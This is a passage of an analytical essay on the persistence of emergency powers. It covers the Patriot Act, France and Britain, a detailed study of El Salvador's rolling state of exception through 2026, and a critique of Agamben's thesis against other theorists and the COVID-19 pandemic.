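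Congress extended both provisions several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the bulk collection. The provisions expired on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored them the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection of phone records. They expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them, although the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

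In *We Are Already in a State of Emergency*, Kleinfeld (2017) uses the Patriot Act to illustrate legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's argument that legislators watch emergency powers closely at first, gradually get used to them, and then write them into ordinary law, which becomes the new standard for judging what is normal.

### Whether transfer ends an emergency or entrenches it

The argument for moving emergency powers into ordinary law is that a government should not treat a permanent problem as temporary by renewing an emergency every few months. In an ordinary bill, parliament can define each power, remove those it no longer needs and give judges a role. France's emergency allowed the minister to confine climate activists, but under the 2017 law he would have to show a link to terrorism. Gauvain argued that the bill did not simply copy the emergency into ordinary law, and the table largely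 supports him.

Ní Aoláin also prefers ordinary law in principle. Her report to the UN Human Rights Council, *human rights challenge of states of emergency* (Ní Aoláin, 2018), says that many states would do better to fight terrorism with ordinary law than with exceptional measures. By ordinary law she means the normal legal system with its usual protections, so this is consistent with her criticism of France. She calls it "somewhat deceptive" to let an emergency act expire and pass the same powers again without the word "emergency" in the title. She considers a power exceptional if it restricts rights as severely as an emergency power would.

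This test is hard to apply to powers that parliament has changed. A search that a judge approves beforehand is close to ordinary criminal procedure. Confining someone to a town for a year without charge is much further from it, even though the French measure is milder than house arrest. The argument that France no longer uses emergency powers is therefore good for searches but fairly weak for restrictions on movement.

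Moving emergency powers into ordinary law also removes some checks. Committee minutes from the Assemblée nationale show that parliament had to reauthorise the search power specifically each time it extended the emergency. In May 2016 it chose not to reauthorise it. A state that ends its derogation also stops reporting to the other treaty members on how it uses these powers. Ending the derogation is an improvement if the state has restored the rights in question, as Britain did when judges took over decisions on detention. Ní Aoláin argues that the state should still derogate if the restrictions remain severe.

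She also thinks that emergency powers are easier to end when they are not hidden in ordinary law, and the British and American cases mostly support this. Britain's exclusion orders, its 28-day detention limit and the last two temporary provisions of the Patriot Act all ended because a legislature did not renew them. Permanent powers can also be ended, but London's suspicionless searches continued for years until a court in Strasbourg ruled against them. However, a sunset clause doesn't guarantee that a power will end, as the French law showed in 2021.

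The other fear is that permanent powers leave governments with more power at the start of the next emergency. Turkut, writing for Verfassungsblog, argues that governments build on the powers and experience they gained in earlier emergencies. Ní Aoláin adds that governments extend such powers to other crimes. Some countries, for example, set up special courts for terrorist suspects and later used them for criminal gangs.

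The Terrorism Act 2000, which came into force in February 2001, was supposed to give Britain a lasting set of counter-terrorism powers. After the attacks of 11 September, the government decided that these were not enough. By December it had derogated again and obtained the power to detain foreign suspects that the Strasbourg judges later examined in *A. and Others*. Moving emergency powers into ordinary law had not prevented another emergency, and the new detention power was added to the permanent ones. This does not prove that the move made the new emergency harsher, since Parliament might have granted the detention power even if the old temporary acts had still been in force.

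## El Salvador since 2022

El Salvador declared a state of emergency on 27 March 2022, after gangs had killed more than 80 people in a single weekend. The legislature has extended it roughly once a month since, most recently on 24 November 2026. The country now has very few murders, according to official figures. Most Salvadorans, unlike the Egyptian protesters of 2011, want to keep the state of emergency, which helped President Nayib Bukele win re-election in 2024.

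### The declaration of March 2022

Two gangs, Mara Salvatrucha and Barrio 18, had extorted and killed Salvadorans for about three decades, and the authorities said that gangs operated in 90 per cent of the country. The gangs murdered 62 people on the worst day of the March killings, according to *Congreso salvadoreño aprueba nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), an Associated Press report in La Nación. Killing on that scale in a country of about six million is an emergency by most definitions.

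The government may have helped to cause the killings. According to ABC Color's *Régimen de excepción en El Salvador cumple 4 años de vigencia* (2026), the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro found that they followed the collapse of a pact between Bukele's government and the gangs. Bukele has denied making any such pact.

The declaration itself, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Decreto N° 333* (2022), cites the rise in homicides "in the last hours". It suspended four constitutional guarantees across the whole country for 30 days:

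- freedom of association
- a detainee's right to know the reason for the arrest and to have a lawyer
- the 72-hour limit on detention before a person sees a judge
- the privacy of letters and telecommunications

Police and soldiers could now arrest people without a warrant, hold them for 15 days before a hearing, and intercept calls and messages without a court order. In later extensions the legislature restored freedom of association but kept the other three guarantees suspended, as Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026) explains.

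### Fifty-seven extensions

The constitution limits a suspension of guarantees to 30 days, but legislators may prolong it "for an equal period" by a new decree if the circumstances that caused it continue. The government interprets this as allowing any number of extensions, citing constitutional case law that permits successive extensions while the causes persist, though a strict reading might allow only one. Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, had replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021, so opponents had little hope of a different ruling. El Salvador's government has never had to let its emergency expire and declare a new one, as Egypt's had to every six months.

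The 57th extension, of November 2026, runs to 26 December. It passed by 57 votes to 1, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). Claudia Ortiz of the small party Vamos cast the only vote against, and two other opposition members were absent. Members had agreed to skip the committee stage, as they did for other extensions that year.

El Salvador's legislature votes every month on whether to extend the state of emergency, and the same majority of 57 of its 60 members has approved one extension after another. The vote is held far more often than Israel's yearly one, but this repeated approval makes it a weaker check in practice than its frequency suggests.

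### The fall in homicides

The official homicide rate fell from 105 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 18 in 2021 and 2.4 in 2023, according to Real.gr's *Ο πρόεδρος του Ελ Σαλβαδόρ αναγνώρισε ότι 8.000 άνθρωποι αφέθηκαν ελεύθεροι*, a Greek version of an AFP report. El Metropolitano Digital's *Asamblea aprueba la prórroga número 50 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the rate was down to 1.3 by April 2026.

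Most of that fall came before the emergency, as critics often point out, but the rate fell faster afterwards, and the emergency probably saved many lives. Between 2015 and 2021 the rate dropped by about a quarter each year on average. At that pace it would have reached about 10 in 2023, four times the official figure. This projection is crude, since the old trend might not have lasted. If El Faro is right about the pact, part of the earlier decline depended on gang leaders who could reverse it in a weekend.

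Critics also say that the official homicide figures leave out suspected gang members killed by police or soldiers, bodies found in hidden graves, and deaths in prison. The official rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to around 80 homicides a year, while Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, has recorded an average of more than 120 deaths in custody a year since 2022. Counting all of those deaths as homicides would raise the rate to about 3.5, still far below the 18 of 2021, and would overstate the killing because some of the prisoners must have died of illness. The dispute over prison deaths therefore doesn't overturn the claim that El Salvador became much safer for people outside its prisons.

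Officials also publish the number of days without a homicide. By November 2026 they had counted 1,377 since Bukele took office in June 2019, including 1,263 during the emergency. The share of days without a homicide rose from about one in nine before the emergency to about three in four under it. Somebody was still killed on roughly one day in four, although Europa Press' *Bukele plantea la "libertad condicional" a cerca del 50% de presos* (2026) reports that Bukele claimed in October that the country had no homicides, robberies or rapes.

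### How many Salvadorans support it

In an interview in Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026), Vice-President Félix Ulloa said, without giving a source, that 97 per cent of Salvadorans want the emergency to continue. A member of Bukele's party told the legislature in March that a CID Gallup poll had found 95 per cent support, but Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026) shows that the figure measured support for the government's security policies in general.

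The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from Iudop, the polling institute of a Jesuit university in San Salvador, which interviewed 1,271 people at home in May 2026, with a margin of error under three points. It found that 68.9 per cent wanted to extend the emergency and 28.6 per cent thought it was time for other measures (Infobae, *Población salvadoreña avala la seguridad pública*, 2026). *Encuesta del IUDOP revela que la economía es el principal problema* (Amaya, 2026) reports that some of those who wanted a change asked for better investigations so that the police would stop arresting innocent people.

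The majority is still large, at more than two to one. Some people may answer a stranger at the door cautiously while the police can arrest on suspicion, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the support. Many Salvadorans had paid extortion money for years or had lost relatives to the gangs.

Ulloa said the emergency affects "absolutely nobody" among honest people. He also said it suspends only two guarantees, but the decree then in force also suspended the right to a defence. About 1.5 per cent of the population has been arrested, so a voter can approve of the emergency without knowing anyone who has suffered from it. Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether the state is treating that minority fairly.

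### Wrongful detention, deaths in custody and mass trials

By November 2026 the authorities had detained 93,694 people and obtained over 12,500 convictions, according to the decree described in Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). Bukele has said the state released 8,000 innocent people, whom members of his cabinet call a "margin of error". By these figures, the state has apparently neither convicted nor cleared about 73,000 detainees, some of them more than four years after their arrest.

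Nobody outside the government can say exactly how many detainees are innocent. Socorro Jurídico estimates at least 30,000, a figure Bukele has dismissed as an invention of left-wing organisations. But even by his own figure, about one detainee in twelve was innocent, a high error rate for arrests that can lead to years in prison. Human rights groups had collected 6,889 complaints of abuse by March 2026, 98 per cent of which involved arbitrary detention.

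The same legal aid group had counted at least 580 deaths in custody by October 2026 and says 94 per cent of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member (Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026)). Europa Press cites a lower count of at least 470 from Amnesty International and other organisations. Amnesty warned in June that a temporary measure had become a "permanent system" of mass arbitrary detention and other abuses that might amount to crimes against humanity. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has called for the emergency to end.

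In August 2025, prosecutors had ten days left to charge or release 88,750 people when the legislature changed the Organized Crime Law to give them 24 more months. A judge can add another 12. The Tico Times' *El Salvador extends mass gang detentions until 2027* (2025) describes the plan for about 600 mass trials before 44 specialised judges. Prosecutors would group defendants by gang, alleged crime or the area where they had operated. If all 88,750 went to trial, each case would have nearly 150 defendants on average.

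Excélsior's *Bukele evalúa liberar de forma anticipada al 50 por ciento* (2026) reports that courts have been trying thousands of people in group trials since January 2026, and that lawyers warn the accused will struggle to mount an individual defence. Prosecutors can reasonably try gang leaders together for crimes they planned together, but a group trial is much harder to justify for someone whose main link to the other defendants is the neighbourhood where he lived.

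In October 2026 Bukele announced that his government was reviewing cases and might release about half of the prisoners who had collaborated with gangs. Those released would remain legally guilty and be monitored. He gave the example of a youth who warned a gang that the police were coming, and said that arresting everyone who had ever collaborated would mean jailing a fifth of the population.

According to La Nación's *Bukele anunció que planea liberar hasta al 50% de los presos* (2026), the reviewing commission does not answer to judges or the attorney general, and Bukele called it a kind of "third form" of justice. Abraham Ábrego, legal director of the human rights group Cristosal, welcomed a review but objected that only courts can decide who is guilty. Under this plan, an innocent person would owe his release to the president whose government imprisoned him, and would still have a criminal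 record.

### Success as a reason to continue

The legislature's reasons for the state of emergency have changed since 2022. Legislators passed the original decree in response to a sudden rise in murders. In the decree of May 2026, they cited 1,218 days without homicides and more than 92,300 arrests. They wrote that these results "confirm the effectiveness of the mechanism" and reveal "the need to ensure its continuity". The White House made a similar argument about falling overdose deaths, but El Salvador's legislators wrote theirs into the law.

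The remaining threats are smaller than the ones that started the emergency. In September the government cited drug dealing, gang symbols on buildings and attempts to recruit young people. In November it added gang members abroad who were trying to send orders home. In October Bukele compared the emergency to chemotherapy for a cancer that was now in remission. "If we withdraw the chemotherapy, the cancer will return," he said, according to Infobae's *Bukele evalúa liberaciones anticipadas por el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). He added that he would love to lift the emergency but gave no date. The comparison offers little support for an open-ended emergency, because doctors normally plan an end to chemotherapy and then watch for a relapse.

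Officials have suggested several conditions for ending the emergency. Revista E&N's *Salvadoreños califican a presidente Bukele con nota de 8,24, según encuesta* (2026) reports that legislators justified another extension in June 2026 by saying gains could be lost if the gangs' activity was not "completely eradicated". No country has ever eradicated crime completely. According to the August request, the gains had to be consolidated before the government would consider lifting the measure (Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026)), but it is unclear how anyone would tell when that had happened. Ulloa said the emergency would end "when the people want". That condition could be met, but the constitution makes an extension depend on whether the original circumstances continue, not on public approval of the results.

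*The Hemisphere of Exceptions* (Tobin, 2026) finds the same difficulty across Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments increasingly use emergency powers against chronic problems. A government can tell when a wave of killings has ended, but some organised crime will always remain. Honduras has repeatedly extended its emergencies over extortion, and Jamaica declares them in the same districts year after year.

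Bukele's supporters have a serious argument for keeping the emergency powers, because the gangs recovered from earlier crackdowns and showed in March 2022 how quickly they could start killing again. Christian Guevara, who leads the ruling party in the legislature, says the gangs are weak but still exist and could return more aggressively. Results achieved under emergency powers cannot by themselves show that the country would stay safe without them. But the government could test this in stages, for example by restoring the 72-hour detention limit in one part of the country. It has already restored freedom of association everywhere.

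The number of arrests is another possible measure of how strong the gangs still are, but a weak one, because the police can arrest people on little evidence and, by Bukele's own account, thousands of those they arrested were innocent. The authorities arrested nearly 2,200 people a month on average until August 2025, and only about 330 a month since then. Bukele treats the daily capture of gang members as proof that the gang problem remains.

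### What is now permanent law

Several of the harshest measures no longer depend on the monthly vote. The legislature made gang membership itself a crime, with prison terms of 20 to 40 years and up to 60 for leaders. The Organized Crime Law contains the rules for mass trials and the longer deadlines for charges. In March 2026 legislators amended the constitution to allow life imprisonment for murderers, rapists and "terrorists", a term that covers gang members because the state classifies the gangs as terrorist organisations. Later that month they extended the penalty to minors, according to an AFP report carried by the Greek news site Zougla.

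If the emergency ended, detainees would still face prosecution and would not automatically go free, the criminologist Misael Rivas explains in Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026). This weakens the fear that lifting the emergency would put tens of thousands of gang members back on the streets. Lifting it would mainly affect the few hundred people whom the police arrest each month, who would again have the right to a lawyer from the start and to see a judge within three days.

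## Agamben's thesis that the exception has become the rule

In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that modern governments, including democratic ones, increasingly rule by suspending the law. He uses "state of exception" to mean a suspension that the law itself makes possible. He took the concept from the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the idea that the exception had become permanent from the critic Walter Benjamin. His main historical example is Germany, where the Nazis governed for twelve years under an emergency decree of February 1933 that they never revoked. The emergencies in Egypt, Israel, the United States, France, Britain and El Salvador can be used to check how well the thesis holds elsewhere.

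### Schmitt, Benjamin and Agamben

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt, who later became a jurist for the Nazi regime, defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". He reasoned that legal rules work only in a normal situation, which somebody has to create and protect. No rule can describe in advance every danger that might destroy that situation, so he argued that the sovereign is whoever decides when such a danger exists and what to do about it. In *Details, Details, Details*, an essay on Schmitt, Owen quotes Schmitt's remark that this definition concerns a "borderline case" and not routine.

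Schmitt still wanted to keep the exception within the legal order. He argued that the sovereign suspends the constitution to restore the conditions in which it can apply again. A year earlier, he had described the temporary dictator on the Roman model, who suspends a constitution to save it, and the "sovereign" dictator, who founds a new one. In *Legalizing Lawlessness*, a long review of Agamben's book, Humphreys (2006) explains that Schmitt treated the violence of both as legitimate, unlike other violence outside the law.

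Benjamin wrote his theses on history in 1940, the year he died while fleeing the Nazis. In the eighth he wrote that, for the oppressed, the state of exception "is not the exception but the rule", and that the task was to bring about a "real" state of exception, which would help in the struggle against fascism. Agamben reads this as an answer to Schmitt, who justified the exception as a way to restore normality. An exception that never ends cannot do that, so Schmitt's justification fails. The violence that remains has no connection with law, even if the government claims it does.

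Agamben first developed his own theory in *Homo Sacer* (1995). The title refers to a figure in Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. Agamben calls a life stripped of legal and political status in this way "bare life", and holds that sovereign power consists above all in producing it. *State of Exception*, which appeared in English in 2005, applies the idea to emergency government. His thesis combines four claims:

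- Since the First World War, the exception has become a normal technique of government.
- Law contains the means of its own suspension.
- Nobody can any longer tell the norm and the exception apart.
- People therefore face power without legal protection.

A government could use emergency powers routinely without leaving anyone outside the law, so evidence for one claim may do little for another.

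### Emergency as a normal technique of government

Agamben traces the modern state of exception to revolutionary France rather than to absolute monarchy. The revolutionaries provided for a state of siege, in which a military commander took over policing from the civil authorities. After Napoleon's decree of December 1811, French legal doctrine also recognised a "fictitious or political" siege, which did not require an enemy army. The First World War spread exceptional government to all the countries that fought in it. Humphreys summarises how governments then used the same methods in peacetime, against financial crises in Germany in 1923 and France in 1925 and against strikes in Britain in 1920. In 1933 Roosevelt asked Congress for powers against the Depression as great as those he would have in an invasion.

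The national cases support this claim better than the other three. Israeli ministers used emergency regulations to settle labour disputes and house immigrants, American presidents use emergencies to run sanctions, and Egypt sent breaches of price controls to emergency courts. Germany did much the same in the 1920s. According to Neocleous (2006), in *The State of Emergency, Capitalism and the Rule of Law*, 44 of 67 emergency decrees issued there between October 1922 and 1925 dealt with economic, fiscal and social problems.

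International counts also show that emergencies are common. Humphreys cites estimates of 30 countries under some form of emergency in 1978 and 70 in 1986. A UN report that Neocleous quotes found that about 100 states or territories had been under a state of emergency at some point between January 1985 and May 1997. But even 70 was fewer than half the world's countries, and the figure of 100 covers twelve years, so it includes short emergencies. Half of the finished European derogations on Wallace's list lasted about nineteen months or less. Most states keep emergency government available as a regular technique but do not use it most of the time.

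Agamben can answer counts of declared emergencies, because he holds that a state of exception does not require a formal declaration. This is reasonable and would let him include France after 2017 and Egypt after 2021. But he then needs another way to recognise an exception, and he offers nothing as usable as Ní Aoláin's test of whether a power restricts rights as severely as an emergency power would. Without such a test, a critic cannot point to any country as a counterexample.

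### How law can suspend itself

Agamben rejects both sides of a long dispute among legal theorists over whether emergency powers belong to the law or are political facts outside it. He starts from the old phrase "force of law", which lawyers use for decrees that are not statutes but bind people as statutes do. In a state of exception, he argues, the ordinary norm remains valid but nobody applies it, while acts that are not law acquire the force of law. The Nazis, for instance, left the Weimar constitution in place and built a second, largely informal structure beside it.

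Agamben's model is the Roman *iustitium*, a standstill of the law that the Senate could proclaim when the Republic was in danger. It freed magistrates from legal limits, above all the ban on putting a citizen to death without recourse to the people. Historians have asked whether a magistrate who killed a citizen during a *iustitium* could stand trial for homicide afterward. Agamben answers that the magistrate had neither carried out the law nor broken it, because no law was in force at the time.

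Agamben is right that legal systems provide for their own suspension. According to a survey that Humphreys cites, at least 147 countries had constitutional provisions for emergencies by 1996. Mubarak's use of a military tribunal against Khairat al-Shatir, whom a civilian court had already cleared, also fits Agamben's description of a norm that is valid but not applied.

It is much harder to find an emergency in which law was absent. Egypt's Law 162 lists the powers it confers. El Salvador's first emergency decree suspended four named guarantees and left the rest of the constitution in force, and Israel's Basic Law lists things that emergency regulations may never do. The American tariff case depended on whether the words "regulate" and "importation" cover a tax. In each country one set of legal rules displaced another, and lawyers could argue about the new set. Brännström, in *How I learned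 to stop worrying and use the legal argument*, criticises Agamben's analysis of law as rigid, and these cases support her criticism, because officials had to interpret rules and sometimes lost arguments about them.

A defender of Agamben could reply that this legal detail is a disguise. Agamben calls the state of exception a fiction through which law tries to keep hold of lawlessness, so he would expect plenty of decrees and renewals. This reply is fairly convincing for Mubarak's Egypt, where the interior ministry ignored court orders to release detainees, but it fails for the United States, where importers challenged an emergency power in court and won.

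### Whether anyone can still tell norm from exception

For Schmitt, the norm and the exception follow each other in time. The sovereign suspends the law, deals with the danger and then restores the law. Agamben argues that the two merge when the law is not restored, because people then have no normal condition to compare with the exceptional one. He thinks the political system then turns into "an apparatus of death".

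In *From Institutional Sovereignty to Constitutional Mindset*, Kuo (2020) similarly argues, in more practical terms, that constitutional controls on emergency powers fail when emergency conditions become hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Constitutions treat these powers as something an official can turn on and later off, and the safeguards are mainly rules about who makes that decision. Schmitt gave it to the chief executive alone. Most constitutions written since 1945 let the executive act for a short time and then require parliament's approval, partly so that a second body can check whether the danger is real. The renewal votes in Israel and El Salvador suggest that Kuo is right.

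Even where the line between emergency and ordinary law has blurred, the two can still be told apart. The French law of October 2017 came from the emergency but differs from it in several ways, such as requiring a judge's approval before a search. Israeli officials have spent years identifying which of their laws depend on the declaration of 1948. Salvadoran lawyers can say exactly which rights would return if the emergency ended.

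The claim is also in tension with the slogan it supports. To say that the exception has become the rule, one has to know how the two differ. If the difference had disappeared completely, nobody could say that things had changed. Agamben's position is easier to defend as a claim about function, meaning that emergencies no longer serve to restore normal law. This version is close to Greene's complaint about permanent emergencies, although Agamben, unlike Greene, thinks a return to normal law is impossible.

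### Power without legal protection

Agamben's chief modern example is the order that President George W. Bush issued on 13 November 2001. The Patriot Act, passed a few weeks earlier, had let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but required him to expel or charge them within seven days. Bush's order authorized indefinite detention and trial by military tribunals. The Taliban fighters whom American forces captured in Afghanistan did not count as prisoners of war and did not face criminal charges. Agamben calls them "simply detainees" and describes their detention as outside "all forms of legal control".

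Agamben believes that this could happen to anyone. Malcolm Bull, summarising the thesis in the London Review of Books (2004), wrote that only luck, not legal status, separated other people from the inmates of the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. Agamben applied the idea widely. According to the encyclopaedia article *Giorgio Agamben*, he refused to travel to the United States in 2004 because new visa rules required fingerprints, which he compared to the way totalitarian regimes had registered people's bodies.

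El Salvador comes closest to what Agamben describes, with about 73,000 detainees whom the state has neither convicted nor cleared. Egypt's long-term detainees under Mubarak were in a similar position. Elsewhere the loss of protection has been much more selective. France's measures fell heavily on Muslims, and Britain's 2001 detention scheme applied to foreign nationals but not to citizens suspected of the same conduct. Most American emergencies do not expose anyone to detention.

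Guantánamo itself came under judicial review. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that foreign prisoners there could ask a judge to review their detention. Congress took that right away in December 2005, and Humphreys concluded the following year that the prisoners' victory had ended up enlarging the area without law. The Court restored the right in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). By then some men had been there for six years, so the courts offered poor protection, but the government could not treat the prison as a place where no law applied.

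Agamben treats the camp, including the Nazi camps and Guantánamo, as a paradigm, an example that reveals the hidden structure of modern politics. Andrew Norris, in *The exemplary exception*, argues that Agamben also accepts Schmitt's view that the decisive choice in political judgment does not follow from any rule. Agamben's choice of the camp as his paradigm, rather than a school or a tax office, then looks like another such decision, one he cannot justify.

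### The missing parliaments and courts

Humphreys admires the book but finds that it offers too little evidence and almost no discussion of institutions. Agamben treats parliaments as a side issue and does not discuss the judiciary, although judges were central to the debate about emergency powers when he wrote. Constitutions also vary in who can declare an emergency. Among the 147 in the survey, the executive alone could do so in 50, parliament had to confirm the decision in another 49, and the legislature alone could decide in 16.

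Humphreys nevertheless thinks that such details do not undermine the main argument, which concerns a change in law worldwide, and that lawyers could build on the book with more precise tools. This seems too generous. If an emergency lapses in one country because its constitution demands a referendum, and continues in another because eight members of parliament turn up to vote, institutions affect who goes to prison and for how long. A theory of emergency government should explain that effect.

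Counting courts and statutes can overstate how much the law constrains a government, as the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has shown. In what he calls a "legal black hole", a statute frees officials from the law or bars judges from reviewing their actions. In a "grey hole", detainees have a tribunal and some procedures, but these give them no real protection. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes may do more harm, because the government can claim to be acting lawfully and judges lend their authority to the claim.

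This distinction preserves part of Agamben's argument. Egypt's emergency courts, whose verdicts had no force until the president confirmed them, were at best a grey hole. A Salvadoran group trial is also at best a grey hole if the judges cannot consider each defendant separately. French judges who rule on unsigned intelligence notes may provide real or nominal review, depending on how hard they question the notes.

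Dyzenhaus reaches the opposite conclusion to Agamben's. In his chapter of Gerstle and Isaac (2020), *States of Exception in American History*, he argues that a state genuinely committed to the rule of law can respond forcefully to an emergency without giving up its principles. Adrian Vermeule, an American law professor, disagrees, arguing in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that black and grey holes are inevitable in American law and that hopes of removing them are utopian.

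The British case on the detention of foreign suspects supports a view in between. In the House of Lords in 2004, Lord Bingham left the question of whether an emergency existed largely to the politicians, as Vermeule would expect, but the judges still ruled against the detention scheme. Humphreys points out that the government replaced the scheme with house arrest and electronic tagging, so the ruling did not restore full liberty. It did get people out of indefinite detention in prison, which a purely formal review could not have done.

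### Violence through ordinary law

Neocleous, a Marxist political theorist, criticizes Agamben from the left. He agrees that emergency powers are permanent but denies that they suspend the law. Governments employ lawyers to justify what they do in emergencies, legislatures pass the necessary acts, and courts usually approve. The US Supreme Court upheld wartime measures against Japanese Americans in the *Korematsu* case, and judges in Northern Ireland rarely posed a serious challenge to emergency laws there. In his view, emergency powers "emerge from within" the law, and people who call for a return to the rule of law misunderstand where the violence comes from.

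Neocleous supports this with a longer history than Agamben's. British governments used an emergency act of 1920 against strikers from 1921 until the late 1970s. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922, which allowed internment without trial, was supposed to last a year. Northern Ireland's parliament renewed it annually until 1928, extended it for five years and then made it permanent. Paraguay's government lifted its state of siege for one day every four years for elections. Neocleous concludes that the "normal times" people want to return to may be a myth.

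Neocleous also reads Benjamin more carefully than most of those who quote him. Benjamin based his remark on the history of the oppressed, which for Neocleous means above all the working class. This reading fits the evidence of unequal exposure to emergency powers better than Agamben's suggestion that everyone is potentially a Guantánamo prisoner.

Malabed (2024), in *We can do anything we want*, extends the argument to the Philippines. Liberals there and elsewhere feared arbitrary rule in emergencies, so they wrote emergency powers into law and gave judges a role in supervising them. Malabed argues that this made martial law and its associated powers seem acceptable, and describes President Rodrigo Duterte's drug war as a normalized emergency.

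Neocleous explains most of the national cases better than Agamben does, since their emergencies worked through statutes and their most durable powers became part of ordinary law. But he goes too far in the other direction. Gerstle and Isaac note that the American constitution has no explicit provision for a state of emergency, so his claim that every constitution provides for emergencies covers the United States only if one counts the clause on suspending habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review his detention. More seriously, if all law is organised violence, it is hard to explain why prisoners care, with good reason, whether a minister or a judge decides on their detention.

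### What the language of exception leaves out

The political theorist Jef Huysmans made a different complaint in a 2008 article, arguing that talk of the exception reduces politics to a confrontation between a sovereign and isolated, defenceless people. It leaves out parties, unions, social classes, campaign groups and other ways people organise. Critics who use this language may then overlook the activities through which people contest emergency powers.

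McLoughlin (2012), in *Giorgio Agamben on Security, Government and the Crisis of Law*, reports a similar criticism from Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who thought the focus on exceptions distracted from economic and legal structures of power. They seem to have changed their minds, because Neocleous quotes an earlier book in which they wrote that the exception had become the rule.

Agamben could answer that he is describing the disappearance of politics and regrets it. Near the end of his book he writes that politics has suffered a "lasting eclipse" because law has contaminated it. But politics did not disappear in the countries examined here. Egyptian protesters made ending the emergency one of their main demands in 2011, and an Israeli civil rights group pursued a petition for thirteen years. El Salvador is a harder case for Agamben. His theory about a sovereign and bare life does little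 to explain a president who wins re-election partly because voters like the emergency.

### Lazar's case for continuity

The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), argues that Schmitt, Agamben and many of their liberal opponents wrongly divide the world into a normal condition with rules and an exceptional one without them. In her view, the same values apply in both. States limit rights for the sake of order every day, for instance when they imprison criminals. An emergency's unusual urgency and scale change the balance between order and liberty but leave rights in force. When an emergency power is justified, it is justified for the same kinds of reasons as an ordinary one.

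Lazar also thinks the idea of an exception is dangerous, because if norms do not apply in an emergency, an official cannot violate them and is free to do anything. In her chapter for Gerstle and Isaac, she argues that constant talk of a state of exception weakens people's belief in the rule of law and so helps to bring one about. She insists that breaking the law does not stop it from applying.

Her example is Hawaii after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The army took over the government and kept the civilian courts closed even after cinemas had reopened. A military court sentenced a man named Spurlock to five years' hard labour without a trial after he got into a scuffle with another civilian. When he tried to take his case to the Supreme Court, the authorities released him, and they did the same with other petitioners, apparently to avoid a ruling. The Supreme Court eventually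 heard two such cases and held that martial law had not given the army unlimited authority.

For Lazar, the ruling shows that the law had applied all along. Lazar is right about the legal position, since judges could later call the army's conduct illegal. But the Supreme Court ruled only in 1946, after martial law had ended. Someone serving hard labour in 1942 would have noticed little difference between a law that did not apply and one that nobody enforced, so Agamben's description fits the prisoner's experience fairly well.

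Lazar accepts that an emergency can last a long time. She compares it to cancer, which needs urgent treatment until the patient is cured or in remission. That standard would count against Bukele, who also used a cancer comparison but called for treatment to continue during remission. She also favours time limits, because the longer a threat lasts, the more time a legislature has to pass a considered law. Her approach is better than Agamben's for judging a particular power, but it could make permanence easier to accept, because a government can more easily justify keeping an emergency power if it differs from ordinary powers only in degree.

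### The COVID-19 pandemic as a test

The pandemic was an unusually good test of the thesis because Agamben applied it before anyone knew how events would turn out. On 26 February 2020, days after the first outbreak in northern Italy, he published an article called "The Invention of an Epidemic". He cited an Italian research council's statement that most infections were mild, and called the government's measures frantic and unjustified. He suggested that terrorism was exhausted as a reason for exceptional measures and that an epidemic offered the ideal pretext for extending them.

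The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend of Agamben's, replied the next day that the virus was dangerous and that governments were only doing what it forced them to do. He added that Agamben had once advised him against a heart transplant, and that he would have died if he had listened. Within weeks, hospitals in Lombardy could not cope with all their patients. By the end of March 2022, more than 150,000 people in Italy had died of the disease.

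In March 2020 Agamben wrote that governments would probably try to continue their experiments after the health emergency ended, by keeping universities closed, moving teaching online and stopping people from meeting to talk about politics or culture. He later criticised mask rules and vaccination passes as further parts of an expanded state of exception, according to *Giorgio Agamben*.

Governments lifted nearly all of these measures. Italy ended its state of emergency on 31 March 2022 and dropped the vaccination pass for most purposes a month later. Universities reopened and political meetings resumed. The World Health Organization declared the global emergency over on 5 May 2023, and a separate American public health emergency lapsed six days later, as CounterPunch's *States of Emergency and States of Exception* (2023) notes.

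Some legal changes did last. If Egypt declares another state of emergency, it could use the powers that parliament added during the pandemic, and later governments could cite Israel's phone tracking and England's lockdowns as precedents.

Agamben's defenders put more weight on habits of government than on particular rules. Matthew Crawford, in an interview with UnHerd (2023), said that emergency had become the "idiom of government" after 2020, so that when one emergency passes, another takes its place. He expected climate change to be next because it has no foreseeable end. Agamben's supporters did not treat the lifting of the measures as a refutation. The introduction to an English translation of his essay *The Two Faces of Power* (2023) still mentions "the state of exception under which we live today". Agamben published the original in March 2023, a year after Italy's emergency ended.

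Agamben was right that governments of every kind would turn quickly to emergency powers and that most people would accept them, but he was wrong about the epidemic and mostly wrong about what would follow it. If the end of lockdowns, passes and mask rules does not count against his thesis, it is hard to think of anything that would. Crawford's forecast has not done well so far. Many parliaments and city councils have declared climate emergencies, but these are mostly symbolic and grant no powers, while the American energy emergency has kept coal plants open.

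## Why emergencies last and what has ended them

The table compares the five national cases by who declares the emergency, who can renew it or refuse to, what threat the government names, and what event would end it.

| Case | Who declares it | Who renews it, and might they refuse? | Threat named | Event that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
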